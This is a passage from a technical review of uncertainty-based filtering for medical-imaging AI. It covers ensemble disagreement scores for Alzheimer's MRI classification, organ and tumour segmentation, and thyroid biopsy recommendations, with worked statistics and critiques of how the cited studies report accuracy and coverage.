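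| Ensemble | Newer Massachusetts General scans: all | Accepted (coverage) | All five sets: all | Accepted (coverage) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 63.3% | 72.5% (58%) | 57.9% | 68.4% (31%) |
| Confounded | 63.4% | 72.3% (60%) | 56.8% | 62.0% (37%) |
| Adversarial | 64.9% | 84.6% (42%) | 57.9% | 79.2% (18%) |

Without a filter, the adversarial and baseline ensembles were equally accurate overall, at 57.9%. The benefit of adversarial training appeared only after filtering, which raised accuracy by 21 percentage points for the adversarial ensemble, 11 for the baseline and 5 for the confounded one.

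A likely reason is that networks with access to a shortcut can all use the same one. If every member of the baseline ensemble treats signs of old age as signs of Alzheimer's, they will confidently agree on the wrong diagnosis for a healthy 85-year-old. Removing age from the features would prevent this kind of agreement. The adversarial ensemble's lower coverage fits this explanation, but the researchers did not examine individual errors to confirm it.

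Part of the advantage may also come from the lower coverage itself, so a fair comparison needs equal coverage. The adversarial ensemble accepted 706 scans and the baseline 1,238. Lowering the adversarial ensemble's threshold until it also accepted 1,238 would have added 532 scans it had refused. If it classified those no more accurately than its refused scans overall, its accuracy would have been 68.0%, slightly below the baseline's 68.4%. It would probably have done better, because the added scans would be the refused ones with the highest scores. But to keep its full lead of 10.8 points, it would have had to classify 79% of the added scans correctly, the same rate as on the 706 it originally accepted.

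A risk-coverage curve for each ensemble would show how accuracy changes as more scans are excluded. The paper reports only two points on each curve, one with every scan accepted and one at the threshold of 0.9.

### What the threshold and the small sets leave uncertain

The arbitrary threshold of 0.9 is less worrying than one chosen because it gave the best test result. But a hospital that wanted to use the networks' answers for half its patients and exclude the rest could not find the expected accuracy in the paper.

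Scores above 0.9 also overstated accuracy. Each accepted scan had an average probability of at least 0.9, so if the scores were well calibrated, at least 90% of the accepted answers would be right. Only 79.2% were right on the age-matched scans, and 75.4% on the older Brigham scans.

Averaging several networks does not reliably fix such overconfidence. In *Decision Strategies in AI-Based Ensemble Models in Opportunistic Alzheimer's Detection*, Hammonds, Eftestøl and colleagues (2025) trained ensembles for each of three network designs to distinguish healthy people, people with mild cognitive impairment (a milder loss of memory or thinking that often precedes dementia) and people with Alzheimer's. Combining the networks reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy, but the best ensemble of each design still had a gap of 0.14 to 0.24. The scans came from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging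 Initiative (ADNI), a research collection with a standard scanning protocol, which should make calibration easier than in routine hospital data.

Two of the three accuracies in the abstract rest on very few scans. The 90.3% for Brigham comes from 28 correct answers out of 31, which is compatible with a true accuracy between about 75% and 97%. The 81.0% for other hospitals comes from 17 out of 21, which is compatible with about 60% to 92%. Neither set is large enough to show whether the filter worked better or worse than on the older Brigham scans.

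Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat scans as independent when many patients had several. Massachusetts General Hospital's *Artificial Intelligence Approach May Help Detect Alzheimer's Disease* (2023), a press release about the study, reports 37,995 images from 10,804 patients, or about 3.5 per patient. If the ensemble is wrong about one scan of a patient, it is more likely to be wrong about another.

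Repeat patients could also affect the results for the Massachusetts General set. The researchers separated training and test scans by hospital and date, but do not say whether people scanned before 2019 appear again in the later set. If some do, the networks may have been more confident about them, which would help explain why coverage was 42% in that set and 11% to 21% elsewhere.

### What the Alzheimer's label meant

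Both versions of the paper give the wrong code for Alzheimer's disease in ICD-10, the international system of diagnosis codes. They give G35, but the NHS's *Diseases of the nervous system*, an official British listing, lists G35 as multiple sclerosis and G30 as Alzheimer's disease.

The G35 code in the 2023 paper may be only a misprint. Leming and Im list the correct codes in the 2025 follow-up, G30 for Alzheimer's and G35 for multiple sclerosis. But if the researchers did use G35 in 2023, they counted patients with multiple sclerosis as Alzheimer's patients.

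In the follow-up's data, Massachusetts General had 160 patients with a multiple sclerosis code and 265 with an Alzheimer's code, while Brigham and the outside hospitals had 453 with a multiple sclerosis code and 154 with an Alzheimer's code. The same mistake would therefore have put a larger share of wrong labels into the test sets than into the training set, and could have lowered accuracy at Brigham in particular. The age limit would have reduced the effect, because the patients with multiple sclerosis were 47 to 48 years old on average.

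The prescriptions are a broader problem than the code. Leming and colleagues chose them because hospitals record drugs more consistently than diagnoses, but acknowledge that a drug is an imperfect sign of the disease. In the follow-up, the same four drugs help define a general dementia group of 2,734 patients at Massachusetts General, roughly ten times the number with an Alzheimer's code. The 2023 networks may have learned to recognise people treated for several kinds of memory problems.

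Wrong labels can make a filter look worse than it is. If a patient took one of the drugs for something other than Alzheimer's and ten networks confidently predict "no Alzheimer's", the study counts a silent failure even though the prediction is correct. Nobody knows how many of the 147 silent failures come from wrong labels.

### How exclusion can change the mix of patients

The researchers balanced the age-matched samples before filtering, but the paper does not report how many of the accepted scans came from Alzheimer's patients. The filter can upset the balance if scans with one diagnosis score higher than scans with the other.

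In a hypothetical sample of 500 Alzheimer's patients and 500 people without the disease, the filter accepts 40 of the patients and 160 of the others. The ensemble correctly classifies 20 of those 40 patients and 150 of those 160 others.

| Accepted scans | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| No Alzheimer's | 150 | 10 | 160 |
| Both | 170 | 30 | 200 |

Retained accuracy is 85%, compared with 80% for a system that answered "no Alzheimer's" for every accepted scan. The ensemble missed half of the Alzheimer's patients among these scans. Counting the refused scans as well, it identified 20 of 500 Alzheimer's patients.

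Something similar could explain the 79.2%. If the accepted scans are instead evenly balanced, 79.2% would be a real achievement. Reporting the ensemble's sensitivity (the share of Alzheimer's patients it identifies) and specificity (the share of other people it clears) for the accepted scans would show which is the case.

The problem is more serious for the most publicized figure. On the full test set, without age matching, excluding scans raised accuracy from 73.6% to 90.2%. The press release states that the model detected Alzheimer's risk with 90.2% accuracy across all five sets. It mentions an uncertainty measure but does not say that the figure leaves out 71% of the scans.

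These sets were unbalanced even before filtering. Subtracting the training scans listed in the preprint (4,213 with the Alzheimer's label and 12,608 without) from the press release's totals (11,103 and 26,892) leaves roughly 6,900 and 14,300 for testing. This is an estimate because the two documents' totals do not match exactly. By this estimate, answering "no Alzheimer's" every time would be right on about 67% of the scans, only 7 points below the unfiltered ensemble. If the filter mostly kept scans of younger people without dementia, always giving that answer could be far more accurate on the accepted scans.

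Leming and colleagues compare their accuracy on the scans left after filtering with the 85% to 90% that other teams usually reach on research-grade scans. The comparison favours the filtered result unless those teams also excluded most of their scans.

### A check with cleaner labels

The researchers also trained ensembles to predict a patient's sex from the scan. MRI can show differences between men's and women's brains, and hospitals record sex consistently, so this task avoids most of the trouble with labels.

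With the same threshold, the ensemble accepted 17,984 of 36,765 scans (49%), and accuracy rose from 85.7% to 96.7%. Accuracy after filtering was also steady across hospitals and periods, ranging from 96.0% to 97.2% in the five sets, each of which had at least 700 accepted scans. These results are much stronger evidence than the small Alzheimer's samples that the consensus score identifies errors.

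Cleaner labels might not bring Alzheimer's detection to the same level, because sex may be easier to see. The loss from refusals also differed. By the same subtraction as before, the ensemble would have been right about the sex of 75% of the refused patients, so the filter discarded many useful answers.

The three training methods had almost the same coverage in this task, between 48% and 49%. Accuracy was 96.7% with adversarial training, 96.1% with the confounded ensemble and 94.7% with the baseline. These gaps were much smaller than in the Alzheimer's task, where coverage differed between methods. This comparison does not show that unequal coverage caused the larger gaps, because confounders may matter less for sex than for a disease of old age.

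When predicting sex, the ensemble accepted 46% of the newer scans from Massachusetts General, the hospital that supplied the training data, and 44% to 53% of the scans in the other sets. If unfamiliar scanners were the main cause of refusals, it should have accepted a smaller share of scans from the other sets. It did accept a smaller share of them in the age-matched Alzheimer's task, which suggests that refusals depend heavily on the task as well as on where the scan came from.

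### Tests since 2023

Later researchers have tested related filters on Alzheimer's scans, but none of the studies described here repeated the 2023 test with the same rule in another hospital group.

The follow-up by Leming and Im comes closest in its data. They trained on 183,018 images from Massachusetts General and tested on 125,493 from Brigham and outside hospitals, now including CT and other kinds of scan. But they replaced the consensus score with a distance. If *x* is the list of 128 features that the encoder computes for an image, the score is

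(*x* − *μ*)ᵀ *S*⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)

Here *μ* is the average of the features over the training images with the predicted diagnosis, and *S* is their covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary together. This form of the Mahalanobis distance is large when an image lies far from the training images, even if the network assigns its diagnosis a high probability.

The distances for most of the outside images formed one cluster, and the researchers treated only a smaller group beyond it as out-of-distribution. For every disease they tested, the AUROC was higher on the images they kept, and for the dementias and related disorders it was between 0.82 and 0.94. A filter that measures unfamiliarity directly therefore also improved results across hospitals, apparently with far fewer refusals than the consensus rule. The network, images and measure of success all differed from those used with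 the consensus rule, so the study can't show which filter is better.

In *Enabling uncertainty estimation in neural networks through weight perturbation*, Ferrante, Boccato and Toschi (2024) trained one network on images derived from ADNI scans, then ran it 100 times on each test scan with small random changes to the weights of its last layer. They excluded a scan if its 100 probabilities varied too much. Accuracy rose from 86.8% on all the test scans to 94.7% on the 75% they kept.

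Their percentages are consistent with a test set of 76 scans, of which the network got 66 right. After exclusion, it got 54 of 57 right. The filter had removed 7 of the 10 errors along with 12 right answers, a much better ratio than in the hospital data. But the 95% interval for 54 of 57 is about 86% to 98%, and the researchers chose the best of several thresholds after seeing the test results. The test scans also came from the same research collection as the training scans, so the study didn't test how well the method works at a new hospital.

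*UG-FedDA* (2025) covers three research collections: ADNI, the Australian AIBL and the American OASIS. Its method is federated, so the centres train a shared network without exchanging patients' scans, and it adapts the network to the collection where it will be used. Accuracy in separating mild cognitive impairment from Alzheimer's on OASIS was 93.3% at the strictest uncertainty limit and 80.0% at a looser one. The strict limit gained almost nothing in separating Alzheimer's patients from healthy people on AIBL, where accuracy was 88.6%, compared with 88.4% at the loose limit.

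Accuracy was higher at the next limit than at the strictest one in three of nine cases, although the paper describes it as highest at the strictest limit for every task and collection. The table doesn't list how many scans were accepted, so a reader cannot tell how many were excluded to achieve each gain.

Such omissions are common. *Improving the Clinical Generalizability of Machine Learning-Based Alzheimer's Disease Detection* (Huang, Su and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 83 studies on making dementia detection and related methods work across sites, devices or populations. It found that the studies rarely addressed calibration, uncertainty or abstention, and that the overwhelming majority tested their methods only on existing data.

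## Filtering outlines of organs and tumours

An Alzheimer's network makes one prediction per scan, while a segmentation network, which outlines an organ or tumour, makes one for every point in the image. Most points lie in the background, where the networks' predictions agree even if they disagree completely about the tumour. Engineers therefore need a score that measures agreement on the object itself to filter outlines.

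### Comparing outlines in pairs

Suppose three members each mark four pixels as tumour in an image of 100 pixels. The table shows the seven pixels that at least one member marked.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | ■ | ■ | ■ | ■ | | | |
| Member B | | ■ | ■ | ■ | ■ | | |
| Member C | | | | ■ | ■ | ■ | ■ |

Pairwise Dice is the average Dice score over all pairs of members. *M* members form *M*(*M* − 1)/2 pairs, so three members form 3 pairs and five members form 10. For the three masks above:

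- A and B share three pixels: 2 × 3/(4 + 4) = 0.75
- A and C share one pixel: 2 × 1/(4 + 4) = 0.25
- B and C share two pixels: 2 × 2/(4 + 4) = 0.50

The average pairwise Dice is 0.50. Yet the members agree on 94 of the 100 pixels, because all three mark pixel 4 and none marks the 93 pixels outside the table. A filter based on the share of matching pixels would probably accept this scan, while one that requires a pairwise Dice of 0.8 would reject it. Neither calculation requires an expert's outline, so a hospital can use either one on every new scan.

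Empty outlines need a separate rule, because the formula gives 0/0 when two members both mark nothing. If engineers set the value to 1, the filter accepts a scan on which every member missed the tumour. If they set it to 0, the filter rejects healthy scans that every member read correctly.

### Why averaging over pixels can mislead

A common alternative is to average the prediction's entropy over all pixels in the image. Zenk and colleagues explain that this average depends on the size of the object because large objects have longer edges. The exact position of an edge is often ambiguous, so entropy is high there even in a good outline.

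Averaging entropy over a whole image can make a large organ seem more uncertain than a small one. For example, two images of 100 by 100 pixels might each contain a square organ, one 10 pixels wide and the other 40. Assume that entropy is 0.69 nats, its maximum, at each pixel along the organ's inner edge and zero everywhere else. The small organ has 36 edge pixels, so its image averages 0.0025 nats. The large one has 156, so its image averages 0.0108 nats, over four times as much, although both outlines are uncertain only at the edge. Averaging inside each organ instead reverses the bias. The small organ scores 0.25 nats and the large one 0.07, because edge pixels make up a larger share of the small organ.

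Pairwise Dice also depends on organ size. If two members draw the same square one pixel apart, their Dice score is 0.90 for the small organ and 0.975 for the large one. This matters less if the hospital judges outlines by Dice, since a one-pixel error would lower that score by the same amount. But it could favour pairwise Dice in studies that also use Dice to measure success.

### Kidney tumours in 2023

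An early demonstration of the method used scans of patients who had surgery for kidney tumours. The researchers trained one nnU-Net ensemble on 300 CT scans and another on 300 MRI scans, and kept 50 of each for testing. The five members of each ensemble came from cross-validation. For each test scan, they computed a Dice score for each of the ten pairs of members and compared the median with a threshold.

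The thresholds are based on published Dice scores for agreement between human readers. The CT threshold of 0.90 is the average of results from two studies. The MRI threshold of 0.825 is the average of 0.87 and 0.78, which came from 17 patients with Wilms tumour before and after chemotherapy. Using published scores avoids fitting the thresholds to the test scans, but the scores came from different patients. Wilms tumour mainly affects children, whereas the patients in the kidney study were adults.

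| Test scans | Dice, all scans | Flagged | Dice, accepted scans | Dice, flagged scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT, same source | 0.85 | 8 of 50 | 0.91 | 0.52 |
| MRI, same source | 0.76 | 8 of 50 | 0.85 | 0.28 |
| CT, public collection | 0.67 | 122 of 300 | 0.89 | 0.37 |

The last row shows a test on unfamiliar scans. The CT training set came from patients who had a whole kidney removed, and the scans were taken without contrast dye or at various times after its injection. The public collection, KiTS21, also included patients who had only part of a kidney removed, and all its scans were taken in the same early phase after injection. Its tumours were smaller, with a median volume of 67 millilitres compared with 213 in the training set.

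The share of scans flagged for someone to check rose from 16% to 41%. The accepted outlines were nearly as good as those from the original source, so the filter compensated for much of the loss in quality. The flagged tumours tended to be smaller than those in the training set.

The result also depended on how the researchers summarised the ten Dice scores. The findings below are for the public collection, with the threshold fixed at 0.90.

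| Score compared with the threshold | Flagged, of 300 | Dice, accepted scans | Dice, flagged scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest of the ten | 74 | 0.85 | 0.16 |
| Median | 122 | 0.89 | 0.37 |
| Mean | 130 | 0.89 | 0.41 |
| Lowest of the ten | 162 | 0.91 | 0.49 |

Using the lowest score flags a scan if any two members disagree enough, so it catches more poor outlines but also flags more good ones. *OpenBrain* (2026), a collection of automatically labelled brain MRI scans, uses a compromise for its quality checks: the 25th percentile of the Dice scores from three members, pooled over all brain regions. Poor agreement on a quarter of the regions therefore lowers the result even if the members agree well on the rest. *OpenBrain* also measures how much the volumes differ between members, because outlines in roughly the same place can still differ in size.

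### A comparison on six datasets

Zenk and colleagues compared pairwise Dice with other filters on six public datasets. Five contain 3D scans, and the sixth contains single slices from brain MRI.

| Dataset | Familiar test cases | Shifted test cases | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour, single MRI slices | 313 | 1,252 | Artificial corruption |
| Brain tumour, MRI | 50 | 50 | Low-grade tumours, scarce in training |
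| Heart, MRI | 60 | 390 | Three scanner makes absent from training |
| Prostate, MRI | 6 | 86 | Institutions absent from training |
| Covid-19, lung CT | 39 | 70 | Institutions absent from training |
| Kidney tumour, CT | 122 | 0 | Nothing |

Only the slices were artificially corrupted. The heart, prostate and Covid-19 datasets test what happens when a hospital applies a network to scans from a new machine or place.

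The researchers obtained outlines from a single network, from a deep ensemble of five networks, and from repeated runs of one network with random parts switched off (Monte Carlo dropout). They then compared these ways of scoring a scan:

- the average entropy over all pixels
- the average entropy without a four-pixel band around the edge
- the entropy of the most uncertain small patch
- a statistical model trained to predict the Dice score from features of the uncertainty map
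- pairwise Dice, for the ensemble and the repeated runs
- a separate neural network trained to predict the Dice score from the scan and its outline
- the Mahalanobis distance between the scan's internal features and those of the training scans
- a network trained on expert outlines, which gives unusual shapes a low score

The deep ensemble with pairwise Dice ranked best overall by AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve. On the kidney and Covid-19 datasets, its AURC was more than 0.1 lower than that of a single network with average entropy, so the Dice score of its accepted outlines was more than 0.1 higher, averaged over all thresholds. The average entropy of a single network was clearly better than random refusal only on the heart and prostate datasets.

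The ensemble's AURC is lower partly because its outlines are better. However, on a separate measure of ranking, the ensemble's pixel uncertainty also did better than the single network's on every dataset except kidney tumours. Pairwise Dice also needs no extra training. The statistical models helped on most datasets but did very badly on the prostate scans, probably because the training set had only 26 cases.

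Repeated runs of a single network, scored by pairwise Dice, ranked a close second. Much of the benefit therefore appears to come from comparing outlines, even when a single network produces them all. Zenk and colleagues recommend repeated runs for teams that lack the resources to train an ensemble.

The researchers repeated the analysis with a measure based on the distance between surfaces, to check whether pairwise Dice had performed best because Dice was also the measure of success. The ranking of the methods changed little. The main exception was the Covid-19 dataset, where the Mahalanobis distance sometimes ranked first.

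The same distance was the best method on most datasets for identifying scans from a shifted source, but it was not among the best for finding poor outlines. The two tasks require flagging different scans, because the networks drew good outlines on some scans from new sources and poor ones on some familiar scans.

### When every member draws the same wrong outline

If all the members mark the same wrong region, pairwise Dice is 1 and the true Dice score is 0. Zenk and colleagues found failures close to this on the kidney dataset, where the members agreed in wrongly marking an additional kidney and masses outside the kidneys. These silent failures occurred on scans from the same source as the training data, so a filter can miss obvious errors even without a change of scanner or hospital.

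Some errors on unfamiliar scans were easier to detect. Several prostate scans were taken with a coil inside the rectum, which changes the image considerably and never occurred in the training data. The networks' outlines on these scans were often badly wrong, but they also differed from one another, so pairwise Dice was low.

Choi and colleagues measured how much the wrongly labelled pixels of different networks overlapped, again using a Dice score. On four tasks, the overlap was 0.34 to 0.44 higher for pairs of networks with the same or closely related encoders than for other pairs. Such networks therefore tend to mislabel the same pixels, which keeps pairwise Dice high even when the outlines are wrong.

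Pairwise Dice is also an unreliable estimate of the true Dice score. Zenk and colleagues found that the two differed substantially on some Covid-19 scans, possibly because experts at different institutions followed different conventions when outlining the disease. Pairwise Dice can still rank scans correctly even then. But applying a threshold based on agreement between human readers, as in the kidney study, assumes that a score of 0.90 between networks means something similar to 0.90 between people.

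### Artificial corruption and real movement

Researchers can degrade a scan by a known amount and measure how the ensemble responds. Shet, Liang and Zhang (2026) did this with brain tumour MRI in *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation*. They trained three networks on the same scans with different random seeds, then tested them on 271 other scans. They added noise, blur, changes in contrast, or a bias field, which makes one part of the image brighter than another.

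Under the most severe bias field, a single network's average Dice score fell from 0.900 to 0.882, and its calibration error increased by about a quarter. Its own uncertainty rose by only about 5%, which gave little indication that its confidence had become less accurate. Disagreement among the three networks rose by about 23% under the same bias field and by about 31% under the most severe blur.

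The percentages exaggerate the difference because Shet and colleagues measured disagreement as a variance, which grows with the square of the distance between members. If each member's probability moved 11% further from the average, the variance would rise by 23%. Measured by distance, the ensemble's response to the bias field was about twice the single network's, rather than almost five times.

The measurements also covered only the region in and around the tumour, which the researchers defined partly from the expert's outline. A hospital has no such outline for a new patient. The study set no threshold for refusing scans and did not report whether a 23% rise is large compared with the normal variation between patients. The study is good evidence that disagreement responds to image quality, but it did not test a working filter.

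The same researchers also entered a competition with 451 scans they had not used in training. A different ensemble, with five cross-validation members, reached a Dice score of 0.875 for the whole tumour, 0.05 below their internal result for single networks. They could not test the ensemble's uncertainty on these scans. In 16% to 19% of cases, it missed at least one of a patient's separate tumours. If every member misses a small second tumour and outlines the main one similarly, the pairwise Dice between members remains high.

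Deliberate movement gives a more realistic test than artificial blur. *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* (Oliveira-Stahl, Schroder and colleagues, 2026) used brain scans of healthy volunteers who had kept still or nodded five or ten times. Three different programs outlined the hippocampus, a structure important for memory. Their combined uncertainty was higher on scans that radiologists rated unusable than on those of medium quality, but it did not differ significantly between medium and good scans. Its correlation with image quality was modest, at 0.30 to 0.36. These scans had no expert outlines, so the researchers could not check whether the most uncertain outlines were wrong.

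### Tests on other collections and hospitals

The largest of the 2026 tests examined individual structures instead of whole scans. In *IMPACT-Seg*, Hémon, Boussot and colleagues (2026) trained networks to outline 126 structures in several types of scan. They tested five networks from cross-validation on 247 CT and 253 MRI scans that none had been trained on, and counted an outline as a failure if its Dice score was below 0.7.

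Their disagreement score is the share of ensemble members that did not vote for the most popular label at each pixel, averaged over the pixels inside the outlined structure. The table shows the AUROC for their 3D networks, which here is the chance that a failed outline is scored as riskier than a successful one.

| Score | CT | MRI |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement inside the structure | 0.94 | 0.92 |
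| Disagreement along its edge | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Entropy of one network, inside the structure | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Size of the outline alone | 0.80 | 0.85 |

Predicting failure from small outline size alone worked better than using a single network's entropy. But size does not explain why disagreement worked, because among structures of similar volume, disagreement still had an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.95, compared with 0.57 to 0.70 for size alone. Averaging over pixels can therefore work if it measures disagreement between networks and excludes the background. Hémon and colleagues did not test pairwise Dice, so their results do not show which score is better.

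Reviewing the most uncertain 20% of outlines would have caught 81% of the failures. If that figure applies to CT and MRI together, about half of the reviewed outlines would have been failures, as would about 3% of the rest, compared with about 13% of all outlines. These figures leave out 88 structures that the network missed entirely, because the uncertainty score is an average over an outline and these structures had none.

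University Hospital Basel supplied 116 of the MRI scans and was also the source of a public collection used in training, so not all of these scans came from new places. Some of the reference outlines may have come from other software, which would make the count of failures less reliable.

Gupta and Singla (2026), in *Cross-Model Agreement as a Deployment-Time Reliability Signal for Automatic Polyp Segmentation*, tested the simplest form of pairwise Dice, with two networks. One network outlined polyps in images of the bowel, and a second outlined them again as a check. Both had trained on one public collection, and the test images came from four others. An outline counted as a failure if its Dice score was below 0.5.

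| Second network | AUROC, all 1,223 images | AUROC, images where both networks drew an outline |
|---|---|---|
| Same design, separate training run | 0.923 | 0.783 (975 images) |
| Different design | 0.960 | 0.876 (1,046 images) |

The right-hand column better shows how much a second network helps. If an image is known to show a polyp, an empty outline is obviously wrong and can be found without comparing networks. The two results in that column come from different sets of images, but the advantage of a different design was statistically significant on the full set.

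A third network, MedSAM, also had a different design but reached only 0.863 on the full set. It requires a box marking the area to search, and the researchers drew the box around the first network's outline. If that outline was in the wrong place, the box was too. A different design helps less if one network depends on another's output.

Filtering can lead to many unnecessary reviews. In a separate part of their study, Oliveira-Stahl and colleagues used the average entropy of the three hippocampus programs to flag failures, meaning outlines with a Dice score below 0.82. They tested this filter on a research collection and on two groups of patients from a London hospital. It caught 91.7% of the failures, but only 44.2% of the outlines it flagged were failures. They estimate that in a group of 100 scans, a clinician would have to review about 35 outlines to find 15 failures.

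Each dataset had its own threshold, which was chosen using 30% of its outlines and tested on the rest. One dataset had only eight patients, so its threshold was based on about five outlines. To follow the same procedure, a hospital would first need experts to outline some of its own scans.

An ensemble can also outline tumours well at a new hospital while underestimating its errors. In *Segmenting with confidence through uncertainty quantification for brain tumor imaging*, Guennoun, Nedelec and colleagues (2026) trained ensembles of five networks to outline meningiomas, a common type of brain tumour, on scans from the University of California San Francisco (UCSF). The system converts the networks' uncertainty into a range that should contain the tumour's true volume 95% of the time. They tested it on 68 UCSF scans and on scans of 353 patients from Duke University.

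| Ensemble | Median Dice, UCSF | Median Dice, Duke | Ranges containing the true volume, UCSF | Ranges containing the true volume, Duke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five networks of one design | 0.95 | 0.92 | 87% | 60.6% |
| Networks of different designs | 0.93 | 0.93 | 93% | 72.8% |

The outlines remained good at Duke, but the volume ranges were too narrow far more often than at UCSF. Image preparation may explain part of the change, because software had removed the skull from the Duke scans but not the UCSF ones. At both hospitals, wider ranges still tended to go with larger errors in volume. Doctors at Duke could therefore have used the width of the range to decide which outlines to check first, but they could not have trusted the range to contain the true volume 95% of the time.

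## Whether a fixed threshold survives a move to a new scanner or hospital

Engineers choose a threshold using scans from one place, and a hospital elsewhere may then apply it unchanged. The networks may make more mistakes on the new scans. Their disagreement scores may also rise or fall, so that the same threshold accepts a different share of scans. Suppose a filter accepts 60 of every 100 scans at the original hospital, and the networks are right on 57 of those 60. The table shows three possible results of a move, with invented numbers.

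| | Accepted, of 100 | Right | Retained accuracy | Silent failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original hospital | 60 | 57 | 95% | 3 |
| Refuses more, keeps its accuracy | 20 | 19 | 95% | 1 |
| Refuses more, still loses accuracy | 20 | 15 | 75% | 5 |
| Accepts as many, loses accuracy | 60 | 45 | 75% | 15 |

A filter that refuses more scans and keeps its accuracy is safe, but radiologists here have to read 80 scans instead of 40. If it also loses accuracy, they do the same extra work and still can't trust its answers on the scans it accepts. A filter that accepts as many scans as before but gets more of them wrong is the most dangerous, because the daily workload stays the same and gives no sign of the problem.

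A hospital can count refused scans without knowing any diagnoses, but it has to check the networks' answers to measure accuracy on the accepted scans. A jump in refusals therefore shows that something has changed, but neither a jump nor a steady refusal rate shows whether the accepted answers are still reliable.

The kidney-tumour filter flagged far more scans in an outside collection, and the outlines it accepted were almost as good as before. The Alzheimer's filter also rejected more scans at other hospitals, but most of the sets of accepted scans were too small to show whether accuracy held.

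### Thyroid images from a second collection

Sadib and colleagues trained five networks on TN5000, a public collection of 5,000 thyroid ultrasound images, then fixed the networks, the adjustment of their probabilities and every threshold. They tested this system on 614 images from TN3K, another public collection, without using the new labels to change anything.

| Before filtering | TN5000 | TN3K |
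|---|---|---|
| Images that showed cancer | 71.5% | 38.4% |
| AUROC | 0.938 | 0.787 |
| Calibration error | 0.014 | 0.190 |
| Accuracy | 88.8% | 66.8% |
| Cancers called cancer | 94.9% | 82.2% |
| Benign nodules called benign | 73.6% | 57.1% |

On the TN3K images, the ensemble was only 5 percentage points more accurate than answering "benign" every time, which would have been right on 61.6% of them. Its probabilities were also off by 19 percentage points on average, which matters because the system applies cut-offs to them to decide who needs a biopsy.

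The system returns a result only for images that pass a gate on mutual information. For those images, it returns "no biopsy" if the average probability of cancer is below a lower cut-off, "biopsy" if it reaches an upper one, and neither if it falls in between. For the main outside test, the researchers used a strict gate, which they had set so that half of a group of TN5000 images would pass.

Only 126 of the 614 TN3K images (20.5%) passed the threshold. Of these, 26 had intermediate probabilities, so the system gave an answer for 100 images and sent the other 514 (83.7%) to radiologists.

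Accuracy fell even though the filter had excluded far more images. The system recommended a biopsy for 94 images, of which 72 (76.6%) showed cancer. The researchers had chosen the upper cut-off so that at least 95% of such recommendations would be right. The 95% interval for 72 of 94 is about 67% to 84%, so chance does not explain the shortfall. The system suggested no biopsy for six images, all benign, but six correct answers are compatible with a true error rate as high as 39%.

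The mistakes would have led to 22 unnecessary biopsies but no missed cancers, although the system gave no answer for 164 of the 236 cancers and referred them to a radiologist. The filter still helped somewhat. Without it, if the system had recommended a biopsy whenever the probability was above 0.5, only 54.5% of its recommendations would have been right.

Part of the shortfall comes from the mix of patients, since biopsy recommendations are less often right where cancer is rarer. A looser gate, set to pass 80% of images, allows an estimate of this effect, because the paper gives its results on both collections. On TN5000, the system with this gate recommended a biopsy for 79.8% of cancers and 10.4% of benign nodules, and 95.1% of its recommendations were right. If those two rates had held at TN3K's cancer rate of 38.4%, the share of right recommendations would have been

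(0.798 × 0.384) / (0.798 × 0.384 + 0.104 × 0.616) = 0.83

The actual figure was 62.4%. The mix of patients therefore accounts for about 12 points of the 33-point drop. The other 20 or so points were lost because the system separated cancers from benign nodules less well. On TN3K it recommended a biopsy for 58.5% of cancers and for 22.0% of benign nodules, the latter twice the earlier rate.

### Why looser gates did not steadily reduce reviews

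The researchers applied five frozen settings to the same 614 images.

| Share meant to pass the gate | No biopsy | Biopsy | Sent to radiologists | Biopsy recommendations that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 94 | 514 (83.7%) | 76.6% |
| 70% | 6 | 178 | 430 (70.0%) | 65.2% |
| 80% | 6 | 221 | 387 (63.0%) | 62.4% |
| 90% | 6 | 152 | 456 (74.3%) | 77.0% |
| 95% | 6 | 154 | 454 (73.9%) | 77.3% |

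Loosening the gate reduced radiologists' reviews up to the 80% setting, but reviews rose again at 90%.

The reason is that the researchers chose new probability cut-offs for each setting, using only the TN5000 images that passed its gate. The upper cut-off was the lowest value at which at least 95% of biopsy recommendations were right. A looser gate lets through more doubtful images, so the upper cut-off may have to rise to meet the 95% target, which would leave more images between the two cut-offs.

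The upper cut-off must have risen between the 80% and 90% settings, because the number of biopsy recommendations fell from 221 to 152. With an unchanged cut-off, that number could only have stayed the same or grown, since every image that passes a strict gate also passes a looser one. A higher cut-off also explains why a larger share of the recommendations was right at 90% than at 80%, despite the looser gate at 90%. No setting came near the 95% target.

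At the 80% setting, the system answered for 69% of TN5000 images and was right on 95.3% of them. On TN3K, it answered for 37% and was right on 63.4%, slightly below the ensemble's 66.8% without the filter, because the filter withheld nearly all of the correct "benign" answers.

The cut-offs were unstable even before the move. In each of the five rounds on TN5000, the researchers chose them from a different set of 400 images. At the 80% setting, the upper cut-off ranged from 0.55 to 0.92, the lower one from 0.01 to 0.38, and the share of images sent for review from 22.9% to 39.3%. The cut-offs a hospital adopted would therefore depend partly on which 400 images the researchers happened to use.

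The threshold on mutual information varied less, from 0.0065 to 0.0111 nats. These are very small amounts of disagreement. When members differ only slightly, mutual information is approximately

I ≈ V / (2 × *p̄* × (1 − *p̄*))

where V is the variance between members and *p̄* their average probability. A limit of 0.01 nats therefore allows the members' probabilities a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points around an average of 50%, or 4 points around 90%. Since the networks usually agreed so closely on TN5000, a modest increase in their spread was enough to shut out most of the new images.

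### Disagreement compared with plain confidence

Sadib and colleagues chose mutual information in advance because they wanted to test disagreement between networks. They also ran the whole procedure with variance and with confidence, the higher of the two average probabilities. The table gives the results on TN5000 at the 80% setting, except for AURC, which covers all thresholds.

| Score | AURC | Sent to radiologists | Cancers given "no biopsy" |
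|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.0450 | 31.1% | 0.39% |
| Variance | 0.0362 | 30.0% | 0.22% |
| Plain confidence | 0.0310 | 32.3% | 0.14% |

Mutual information was the worst measure for ranking errors, and the difference was well beyond chance. This is probably because many errors on familiar images come from ambiguous nodules, which mutual information misses when the networks all make similarly uncertain predictions.

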